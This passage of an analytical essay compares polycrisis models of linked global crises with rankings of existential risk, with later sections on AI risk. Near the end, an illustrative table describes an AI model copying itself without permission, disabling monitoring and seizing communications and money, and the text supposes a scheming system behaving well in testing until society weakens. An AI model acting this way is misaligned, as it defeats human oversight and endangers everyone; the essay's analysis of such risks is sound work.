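Stresses such as rising inequality, resource scarcity and climate heating make the basin shallower over years or decades. A trigger, such as a bankruptcy or an uprising, then knocks the ball out. The system is in crisis while the ball is between basins, if this instability seriously harms many people. The crisis ends when the ball settles in its old basin or a new one. If it returns to the old basin and that basin is still shallow, another crisis is likely.

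Lawrence and colleagues apply this to the crash of 2008:

1. **Stresses.** Investors around the world traded opaque securities based on overvalued American houses, and large banks became dependent on one another by holding these securities.
2. **Trigger.** Lehman Brothers collapsed.
3. **Crisis.** Defaults spread through the financial system.
4. **End.** Central banks rescued major banks, cut interest rates and injected huge amounts of money.
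5. **New equilibrium.** Demand and growth stayed weak and interest rates exceptionally low until Covid-19.

Here the trigger is Lehman's collapse in September, while "Synchronous failure" suggests that the global crisis may have begun with petrol prices in June. Which event counts as the trigger depends on where an analyst draws the boundary of the system. Someone who looks only at finance will start with Lehman, and may conclude that better banking rules would have been enough to prevent the crisis.

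The distinction between stresses and triggers matters in practice because, if a stress remains, another trigger will eventually come along. Lawrence (2024), in *Polycrisis in the Anthropocene*, a commentary on the joint paper, gives the example of Canada's record wildfires in 2023. Several politicians blamed them entirely on lightning and careless campers, and ignored the dry conditions that climate change had helped to create. Lawrence admits that the categories are open to dispute. He treats the flight of refugees from Syria as the trigger of Europe's migration crisis in the 2010s, though others might call it a crisis in its own right.

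The model fits two of the dangers in Ord's table poorly. Ord counts a lasting dystopia as an existential catastrophe, but in this model a stable dystopia is a deep new basin, and only the turbulent passage into it is a crisis. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that stability can be terrible, citing slavery and imperialism. The other danger is a very large asteroid. Their diagram joins stresses and trigger with a multiplication sign because they consider both necessary for a crisis, but a large enough impact would wreck even a food system under no stress.

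### How crises connect

Lawrence and colleagues then describe six ways in which stresses, triggers and crises in different systems can affect one another.

| Link | Example from *Global polycrisis* |
|---|---|
| One stress weakens several systems | An ageing population strains both health care and the economy |
| One trigger sets off several crises | Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the resulting sanctions hit energy and food |
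| Stresses worsen each other | Hunger deepens poverty, and poverty deepens hunger |
| A stress in one system produces a trigger in another | Climate heating disrupts habitats and brings people into contact with new animal viruses |
| A crisis in one system adds to stresses or triggers in another | Covid-19 increased inequality, and government spending in response triggered inflation |
| Two crises change each other's course | War draws attention away from the climate, and climate damage intensifies conflict |

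These links can form longer sequences. For example, climate heating drives animals out of their habitats, a virus passes from them to people, and a pandemic begins. The pandemic overwhelms hospitals, causing a crisis in a second system. Overwhelmed hospitals make the pandemic worse, creating a feedback loop.

Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues identify three pathways that can link crises in different systems: common stresses, domino effects and feedbacks between systems. They adapted these from a 2018 comparison of thirty kinds of abrupt change in ecosystems. The Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) offers two kinds of map for tracing the pathways. Domino diagrams show time from left to right and cannot show an effect acting back on its cause, so analysts draw feedbacks in separate loop diagrams.

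*Global polycrisis* describes a loop in which economic turmoil helps nationalist leaders gain power. These leaders withdraw from international cooperation, which worsens the turmoil that their supporters resent. Further loops add weaker climate policy, migration and violence. Lawrence and colleagues stress that these spirals are not inevitable. Lawrence also describes the links from extreme weather to mass migration and violent conflict as more speculative than others, such as the causes of Covid-19.

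The maps may also show where to intervene. Lawrence and colleagues call an element influential if many arrows lead out of it, and vulnerable if many lead in. In their domino diagram, the pandemic is highly influential and inflation is highly vulnerable. But counting arrows gives a weak link the same weight as a strong one, and the result depends on which links they chose to draw. Lawrence and colleagues criticize the World Economic Forum's risk maps, which are based on surveys of business leaders and show which risks people expect to occur together, without showing that one causes another.

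Common stresses and domino effects could plausibly cause the strong correlation between disasters that Ord looked for and did not find. But the framework does not assign them probabilities, so it does not show whether a link is strong enough to matter, as the jump from 2% to 50% does in the two-hazard example.

### Threats from outside and inside

In the 2024 commentary, Lawrence wrote that researchers in the older field often concentrate on exogenous dangers, which arise outside global systems, or on dangers they treat as exogenous. His two examples are an asteroid collision and the emergence of superintelligent AI. He argued that causal maps instead trace crises to the internal workings of global systems and the interactions between them.

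This is plainly right for asteroids. Companies and governments would build superintelligent AI, so it would not be exogenous, though researchers could treat it as if it were. Ord arguably does this, since his estimate leaves out the commercial or military rivalry that might lead people to build such an AI. *Global polycrisis* lists AI among several simultaneous upheavals in global systems, but says little more about it.

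Better relations between great powers might help people deflect an asteroid or survive the famine after an impact, but they would not change the chance of an asteroid approaching Earth. With nuclear war, they would change both the chance of it happening and the world's ability to cope. An analyst who treats war as an external event with a fixed probability will therefore undervalue diplomacy.

Lawrence's contrast is too sharp, though, as a description of the whole field. Avin and colleagues included bad incentives and failures of cooperation among the causes of catastrophe in 2018, and "Climate Endgame" contains a loop diagram in which governments' reactions amplify a food shortage. Even Ord, whose table fits the description best, treats great-power war as a source of other risks. Lawrence did qualify his claim with "often", and it holds up much better for rankings of hazards than for this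 other work.

The two literatures also share authors. Johan Rockström, Marten Scheffer and Will Steffen co-wrote both "Synchronous failure" and "Climate Endgame". Rockström also co-wrote *Global polycrisis*, which cites Kemp and colleagues when it defines catastrophic risk and repeats Baum and Barrett's call for an integrated assessment of dangers. The remaining disagreement is largely about where to start the analysis. Kemp and colleagues start with one hazard and follow its effects through many systems, while Lawrence and his co-authors start with the systems and ask which crises those systems might produce.

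### Buffers and novelty

The economist Noah Smith rejected the idea of a polycrisis in November 2022. Lawrence summarises Smith as arguing that people who use the term overestimate how closely the world's problems are connected, and that the world economy has buffers that soften shocks and can even solve several problems at once. Smith (2023) returned to the subject after two American banks failed, in *Bank weakness is how our economy cools off*, subtitled "Not polycrisis, but stabilization". The title suggests that bank weakness has a stabilising effect because struggling banks lend less, which restrains spending in an economy with high inflation.

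This objection identifies a real gap in the framework. Lawrence concedes that the diagrams in *Global polycrisis* show only positive feedbacks, which amplify change, and that the next step is to add the dampening ones. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a shock of size 1 passes round a loop and returns at 80% of its size each time. The total effect is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If a buffer cuts the return to 30%, the total is 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4. If the return is 100% or more, the shock never dies away. A diagram that shows only amplifying feedbacks looks the same in all three cases.

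The crash of 2008 gives some support to both sides. High oil prices normally increase supply and reduce demand, but according to Homer-Dixon and colleagues, in early 2008 they also attracted speculators who pushed prices higher still, so the ordinary buffer failed. The crisis ended, though, after what Homer-Dixon and colleagues call the largest coordinated intervention by central banks in history. Buffers can therefore fail without the system collapsing, and how often the last ones will hold is an empirical question.

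Other critics deny that anything new is happening. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2023, the historian Niall Ferguson dismissed the polycrisis as "just history happening". The columnist Andreas Kluth argued that people should go back to dealing with crises one at a time. In *Earth's Polycrisis Is No Mere Illusion*, Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and Janzwood replied that global risks are growing, speeding up and increasingly striking together. They pointed to the heat the planet now gains each day, equal to the energy of 600,000 Hiroshima bombs, and to a series of animal-borne disease outbreaks from SARS to Covid-19.

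The heat is certainly new, but the list of outbreaks is weaker evidence because better surveillance also detects more outbreaks. *Global polycrisis* adds that world trade in goods grew twelvefold between 1980 and 2022, but that figure is in current prices, so part of the growth is inflation.

Lawrence does not claim that polycrises are new. In *'Polycrisis' may be a buzzword* (December 2022), he disagreed with the historian Adam Tooze, the term's best-known champion, who had called the lack of single causes and single solutions unprecedented. Lawrence argued that the oil shocks of the 1970s and the collapse of empires had tangled causes too. He does consider the scale of the damage to the planet's ecological systems unparalleled, and that damage endangers all the other systems. Kluth's conclusion does not follow from the historical parallels in any case, because if crises were already entangled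 in the 1970s, that is a reason to study them together, whether or not today's are worse.

History gives less support to the idea that entangled crises usually end in disaster. Lawrence cites a database of 150 past cases, compiled by Daniel Hoyer and colleagues, in which the outcomes range from social collapse to successful reform. The historian Harold James (2024) goes further and argues that such crises tend to produce innovations that leave people richer and safer. Homer-Dixon and colleagues had anticipated this argument in 2015. They agreed that crises can encourage innovation, but said that markets reward it poorly where nobody owns what needs protection, such as a stable climate. They described the century as a race between problems and solutions, with an uncertain result.

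From the left, the economist Güney Işikara argues that talk of complexity hides the real cause, capitalism. Lawrence thinks this oversimplifies the causes, but he accepts that careless systems thinking can hide who holds power and who benefits. He acknowledges that *Global polycrisis* "merely hints" at the politics of global crises.

The concept has since had a mixed reception. *Understanding polycrisis*, a 2025 review, credits the Cascade definition with showing how closely systems and their risks are connected, but attributes continuing disagreement over the term to the ambiguity of the idea. *The polycrisis and the uncertainty possibility space* (2025), in the same journal issue as the Cascade paper, puts more emphasis on uncertainty than on mapping causes. Tooze, who did most to popularise the word, has written that it "no longer seems so apt" as a description of the general scene.

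## AI as a single hazard or a product of connected systems, 2024 to 2026

*Global polycrisis* mentions AI only briefly, as a force transforming the world's information system. The Cascade Institute covered it more fully in *Global Systemic Stresses*, a report dated September 2025 and released that November. In it, Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025) describe fourteen stresses, which are slow processes that weaken nine global systems. They wrote for the financial industry and concentrated on stresses because analysts can track them, whereas triggers are largely random.

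The last of the fourteen stresses is the "propagation of artificial intelligence". It begins in infrastructure, as hospitals, power companies and supply chains hand tasks to opaque and lightly regulated systems. Lawrence and colleagues then trace its effects on five other systems. AI displaces workers, helps people spread misinformation and helps governments watch their citizens. Great powers compete over it, and its data centres use electricity and water that households and farms also need. Six systems is the most that any stress on the list affects, and only three others, including climate heating, affect as many. But Lawrence and colleagues point out that this count measures breadth, not severity, so it is not a ranking like Ord's.

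The report addresses extinction in one sentence, which states that AI creates "non-negligible existential risks", either through an abrupt catastrophe or through cumulative processes. Lawrence is the lead author, so this is his view too, but the report gives no probability. It treats AI as endogenous, as Lawrence had urged in 2024, and describes an arms race that discourages precaution and makes miscalculation more likely, especially if one power achieves a breakthrough.

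Chris Collins followed with a report on AI alone in June 2026, *AI Infrastructure and Data Centre Risks for Canadian Financial Institutions* (Collins, 2026). As an example of a link between systems, the report cites the Iranian drone strikes on data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, which disrupted banking and payments in the region. A war over Taiwan could do far more damage, since one Taiwanese company makes 70% of the world's semiconductors. It would limit banks' computing power and reduce the value of their investments at the same time.

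Collins focuses on dangers to Canadian banks and insurers, and discusses superintelligence only near the end. Collins calls superintelligence and human-level AI "low-probability scenarios" that still deserve consideration. This seems inconsistent with *Global Systemic Stresses*, which Collins co-wrote. That report cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts collectively gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Collins may mean the probability is low within a bank's planning horizon. Collins also defines human-level AI as having human-level self-awareness, but a system would not need to be self-aware to take control.

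### A framework for both literatures

Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, set out to connect research on worst cases with research on polycrisis and systemic risk. Most of them work at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Their framework has four parts: hazards, amplification, vulnerability and latent risk.

Arnscheidt and colleagues class advanced AI, like nuclear weapons and climate change, as a hazard that the global system itself produces. A handful of companies lead its development, and profit and national rivalry give them incentives to move fast. Governments have done little to change those incentives. They see this as part of a general pattern in which competition favours whatever benefits a particular company or state, even if it endangers everyone.

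Amplification is the process by which a hazard causes much more damage than its direct impact. Arnscheidt and colleagues think AI could lead to catastrophe in this way well before it matches human abilities, by destabilising economies or worsening biological and nuclear dangers.

Like Homer-Dixon and colleagues in 2015, they argue that denser connections and growing uniformity have made the world more vulnerable, and they add dependence on technology as another cause. They borrow a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all will.

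Latent risk stays dormant until conditions change. For example, losing the knowledge of older, simpler technologies does no harm until the complex ones that replaced them fail. A power company whose staff could no longer run the grid without AI would face this kind of risk.

Arnscheidt and colleagues say that their own approach, in which a hazard occurs with some probability, can work poorly for dangers that build slowly or set one another off. They think Lawrence's model of stresses, triggers and crises could help, but note that research of this kind usually deals with smaller catastrophes and has produced little on nuclear weapons, pandemics or advanced AI. This criticism fits *Global polycrisis* better than *Global Systemic Stresses*, which briefly covers all three dangers. Lawrence and his co-authors preferred to study harms already happening, while Arnscheidt and colleagues value the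 concept of risk because it lets researchers discuss the worst outcomes clearly. The two groups have begun to work together. The Cascade Institute lists the Cambridge centre as a partner, and Lawrence has written reports with both Arnscheidt and Kemp.

### How separately the field studies its hazards

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, collected 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk and grouped them by the references they share. After discarding irrelevant groups, they had ten clusters. AI, climate change, pandemics and emerging biotechnology each have their own cluster. Other clusters, such as governance and food security, cut across hazards.

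AI receives the most attention, with climate change a close second. Jehn and colleagues found that every cluster shares some references with every other, though sometimes very few. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, because most research on it has no bibliographic connection to this field. A study of how AI might affect nuclear deterrence would therefore have to combine two literatures that rarely cite the same work.

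These results only partly support Lawrence's description of the field. Much of the research concerns one hazard, but the food security cluster, which began in 2015, covers planning for a loss of sunlight from any cause. The method also reveals little about whether researchers analyse interactions between hazards. A paper about AI alone and a paper about climate change alone count as linked if both cite Bostrom's definition of existential risk, and Jehn and colleagues suspect that many of the links arise this way. They say early work assessed each hazard separately, and they give Ord's book as one of the clearest examples. This description comes partly from critics of that approach, since Arnscheidt and Kemp are co-authors.

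### Sudden and gradual loss of control

In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a "decisive" from an "accumulative" route to catastrophe. On the decisive route, a very capable AI system escapes human control and kills or permanently subdues humanity, perhaps quickly. On the accumulative route, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, loss of trust and economic disruption reinforce one another and wear down society's resilience until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

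The accumulative route closely resembles Lawrence's model, with the smaller harms as stresses and the final event as the trigger, and *Global Systemic Stresses* cites Kasirzadeh. The accumulative route also gives researchers who worry about present harms and those who worry about extinction a reason to study some of the same things. But it needs evidence that these harms would add up to an existential catastrophe and not just a worse world. People also respond to harms as they appear, and the buffers that Noah Smith emphasised might work here too.

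Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power slowly, without a collapse. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. A state that needs its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI takes over more of the work people do, that reason weakens. Companies and governments that rely on people would fall behind those that do not, so even leaders who disliked the trend would find it hard to resist. Wealth would then shape politics and culture in ways that speed up the change, until people could no longer reverse it.

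No AI system has to rebel for this to happen, and every step might look sensible to the people taking it. Voters could restrict AI while they still have the power, but they would have to act before the damage was obvious, and they might need other countries to do the same. The early evidence on work is mixed. Collins reports no significant link between exposure to AI and employment across the economy, but one study found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. AI may already be reducing demand for some people's labour, but that is still a long way from a loss of political power.

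### Rankings and forecasts since 2020

Ord kept AI at the top of his ranking when he revised it in 2024. Language models learn from human writing, so he thought they might be easier to give human values than the game-playing systems he had in mind in 2020. But he also thought more intense competition between AI companies had increased the risk.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament involved a much larger group, made up of 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions, and 80 experts, many of them specialists in particular risks. They exchanged arguments for months and earned rewards for persuading one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The table shows the median forecasts for 2100 from superforecasters and from experts on the risk in question. "Catastrophe" means the death of at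 least 10% of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was more likely to kill everyone, which supports the point that a ranking depends on which outcomes it counts. Both groups thought extinction from AI was roughly five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons, whereas Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose because Ord also counts outcomes in which people survive but humanity permanently loses its potential.

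These forecasts are now four years old, and AI has advanced much faster than most of the participants expected. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

This weakens the superforecasters' low estimate of AI risk, but perhaps not by much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gave a 50% chance that AI capable of killing everyone would exist by 2100, and a 0.76% chance that such AI would then do so. The overall risk would be 0.38%. If the forecaster became certain that such AI would exist by 2100, the risk would double to 0.76%, about a quarter of the experts' 3%. To reach 3%, the forecaster would also have to think the AI more dangerous. Faster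 progress is one reason to think so, because it leaves less time to make AI safe.

Some specialists are more worried than these medians suggest. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in *My views on "doom"* (2023). One reason for concern, he had argued in *What failure looks like* (2019), is that training rewards models for scoring well on what people can measure, which may differ from what people want, and that it may favour systems that seek influence. On this argument, AI could go wrong without a wider polycrisis. The 22% figure is a single expert's estimate, not a measured probability.

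### An AI takeover in Lawrence's terms

The best reason to single AI out is that, unlike a virus or an asteroid, a sufficiently capable AI system with goals of its own could deliberately work against people's defences. It might look for the weakest point in a food system or wait until governments are distracted. It might also copy itself, acquire money and persuade people to help it. Larger grain stocks and safer banks would be of little use against such a system, so people would have to prevent a takeover by changing how they build and control AI.

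The following scenario is an illustration and does not come from Lawrence or his colleagues.

| Element of the model | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Stresses | Companies and states race to build stronger AI and cut back on testing. Power grids, banks and armies come to depend on it. |
| Trigger | A company gives a new model control over its own research computers, and the model copies itself elsewhere without permission. |
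| Crisis | The model disables monitoring and gains control of communications and money. Attempts to shut it down disrupt banks, hospitals and electricity. |
| End | People regain control, perhaps with stricter rules, or the AI system makes its own control permanent. |

The model helps with the first row because it draws attention to the race and the growing dependence on AI, which a story about one badly designed system would leave out. The model's concept of a trigger fits less well. Lawrence and his co-authors treat triggers as largely random, but a scheming AI system would not act at random. It might behave well through years of testing and act only when society was weak enough. Analysts could then mistake a long period without incidents for a sign of safety.

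How much resilience would help depends on how capable the AI is. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system tries to take control. A very capable system might succeed 90% of the time in today's world and 80% of the time in a more resilient one, so resilience would lower the risk of takeover from 9% to 8%. A less capable system might succeed 30% of the time in today's world and 10% in the more resilient one, so the risk would fall from 3% to 1%. Halving the chance of an attempt would instead lower the risk to 4.5% for the very capable system and 1.5% for the less capable one. In this example, resilience reduces the risk more than prevention does for the less capable system, but prevention works much better against the more capable one.

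Much of the disagreement about AI conflates whether connected systems produce the danger with whether making those systems more resilient would limit the harm. Connected systems don't produce the danger from an asteroid, but stored food could still save many lives. An AI takeover clearly would be a product of connected systems, since companies and states build AI under competitive pressure, but making those systems more resilient may not limit the harm. Lawrence could therefore be right about where the danger comes from, and Ord could be right to list AI as a separate risk. Gradual disempowerment is different because the economy might remain stable while people lost their influence over it. Making the economy more resilient would not solve that problem and could even entrench it.

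### What each approach would fund or regulate

Someone who accepts Christiano's argument would spend money on better training methods, tests for deception, and ways to contain a model that misbehaves. Governments would regulate the few companies that build the most powerful systems, and could require them to show that a model is safe before using it to help build the next one.

The Cascade Institute's reports recommend a broader set of measures. Lawrence and colleagues advise regulators to support reporting on stresses across sectors, reduce stresses such as inequality, and coordinate policy between systems. For AI, they suggest following incident databases and an index that assesses the safety efforts of seven leading companies. Collins recommends that financial institutions plan for different scenarios and test how they would cope with losses on AI-linked investments. These precautions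 would help if a war damaged data centres or AI shares crashed, but they would do little to stop a capable system that was already trying to take control.

Even if research on controlling AI succeeded completely and AI systems did exactly what their owners wanted, the owners might still use them to replace workers, watch citizens and fight wars. Preventing gradual disempowerment would require decisions about who owns AI, how governments raise revenue and which tasks humans should keep doing.

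Some measures suit both approaches. An agreement between rival states to slow the AI race would reduce a stress and give researchers more time to make AI safe. Controls on computing power are another example. Arnscheidt and colleagues mention access to computing power as a possible leverage point, where a modest intervention could have a large effect. Collins describes these controls as a risk because they could limit the AI services available to banks. A regulator responsible only for financial stability might therefore oppose a limit on computing power that someone worried about AI takeover would accept even at a high economic cost.
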